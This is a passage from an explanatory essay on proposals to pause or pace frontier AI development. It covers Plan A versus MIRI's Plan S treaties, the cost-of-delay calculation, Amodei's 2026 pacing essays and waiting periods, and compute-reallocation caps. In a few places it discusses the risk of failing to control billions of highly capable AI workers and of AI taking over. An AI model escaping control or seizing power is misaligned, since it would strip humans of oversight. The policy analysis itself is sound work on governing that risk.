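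These estimates imply a limit on how long a pause can last. Astral Codex Ten points out that the main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, and the Iran nuclear agreement barely two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a dangerous model might one day need only a small laboratory's equipment, which inspectors would struggle to find. Supporters of Plan A therefore want to use the pause to solve alignment before the agreement fails.

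MIRI would stop sooner. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), from its technical governance team, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that restricts the scale of AI training and bans dangerous research. It would include verification because the countries don't trust each other. People could keep using current, safe AI. The halt would last until AI could be developed without risking extinction, geopolitical instability or catastrophic misuse.

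The AI Futures Project calls MIRI's proposal Plan S. The two groups agree on much of how a treaty would work but disagree about what to do while it is in force. Under Plan A, AI far more capable than today's would help solve alignment. Under Plan S, people would have to solve it with weaker tools, but they wouldn't have to rely on controlling billions of AI workers as clever as the best human scientists. The choice depends largely on whether a treaty or control is more likely to fail first. Nobody has much evidence about either, since no country has tried to verify a limit on AI research and no developer has controlled AI that capable.

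Others have called for a prohibition without working out a treaty. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) takes a milder position, calling for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models and a serious discussion about whether the most dangerous capabilities should be off-limits.

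### What waiting could cost

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

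The argument from competition is stronger against a company or country stopping alone than against an agreement that both sides can verify, because under such an agreement neither has to risk its lead by trusting the other. Even a country that slows down alone may lose less of its lead than it seems. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American methods, so slower progress in the United States would slow China too. But Chinese companies also make progress of their own.

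Delay would also harm people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later.

As a rough calculation, suppose such AI would save 20 million lives a year, and a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. Counting only those people, a one-year delay saves more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.25 percentage points. Anyone who thinks the risk is several percent, and that a year of safety research would cut it noticeably, should accept the delay. But the delay would lose lives for no benefit if nobody used the time well or a less careful developer caught up.

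Waiting also doesn't have to mean giving up most of the benefits. Plan A would allow very capable AI well before superintelligence, and Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario in which such AI cures cancer by 2035. If people can control such AI, safety and medical progress conflict less. MIRI's proposal would give up more of the benefits because it would hold AI near its current level.

### Pacing in 2026

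In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The signers wanted the ability to slow development but did not ask for a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues use "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given capability level appears in a country or in the world.

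In September Amodei went further and wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. His November essay turned this into proposals for American law. The headings in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, list five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies with access like an employee's, a limit on how fast AI improves itself, and pacing the frontier.

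For the speed limit, Amodei suggests that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for internal AI research. He compares this to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic will try a shorter wait of 14 days before using such a model to make future AI more capable.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea on the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait for each new generation of AI delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay is longer than a single wait because every generation has to wait, but much shorter than the sum of the waits because research continues with the previous generation, which is only slightly worse. If there were six more generations, as Häggström (2026) assumes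 for the sake of argument in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, stopping research completely for 60 days at each one would add 360 days.

Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. By these figures, his waiting period would gain about four months, but they come from one model of a process nobody has observed. Häggström, who wants the race to stop altogether, can hardly find words for how inadequate he considers the 14-day offer.

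Anthropic separately delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that the company was holding itself to a higher standard. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

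In a response that Lifland published on December 1, the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect can be this small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, as does its rivals' work. The delay was meant to make the next model safer, which the estimate doesn't measure. Anthropic held itself to a standard it had not yet met and waited, as an if-then commitment would require, and this has some value even if superintelligence arrives at almost the same time.

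Two weeks earlier, the group had proposed a stronger measure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, independent auditors would verify the figures, and companies would shift capacity from making AI more capable to serving customers and safety research. In one illustration, the share of computing power used for capability research falls from 64% to 19%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to negotiate Plan A or Plan S.

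Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to reach an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race whatever the United States did, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. Amodei appears to believe that American companies can make the risk very small by slowing down at home. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and he doesn't expect AI help with safety research to cut that to a year or two.
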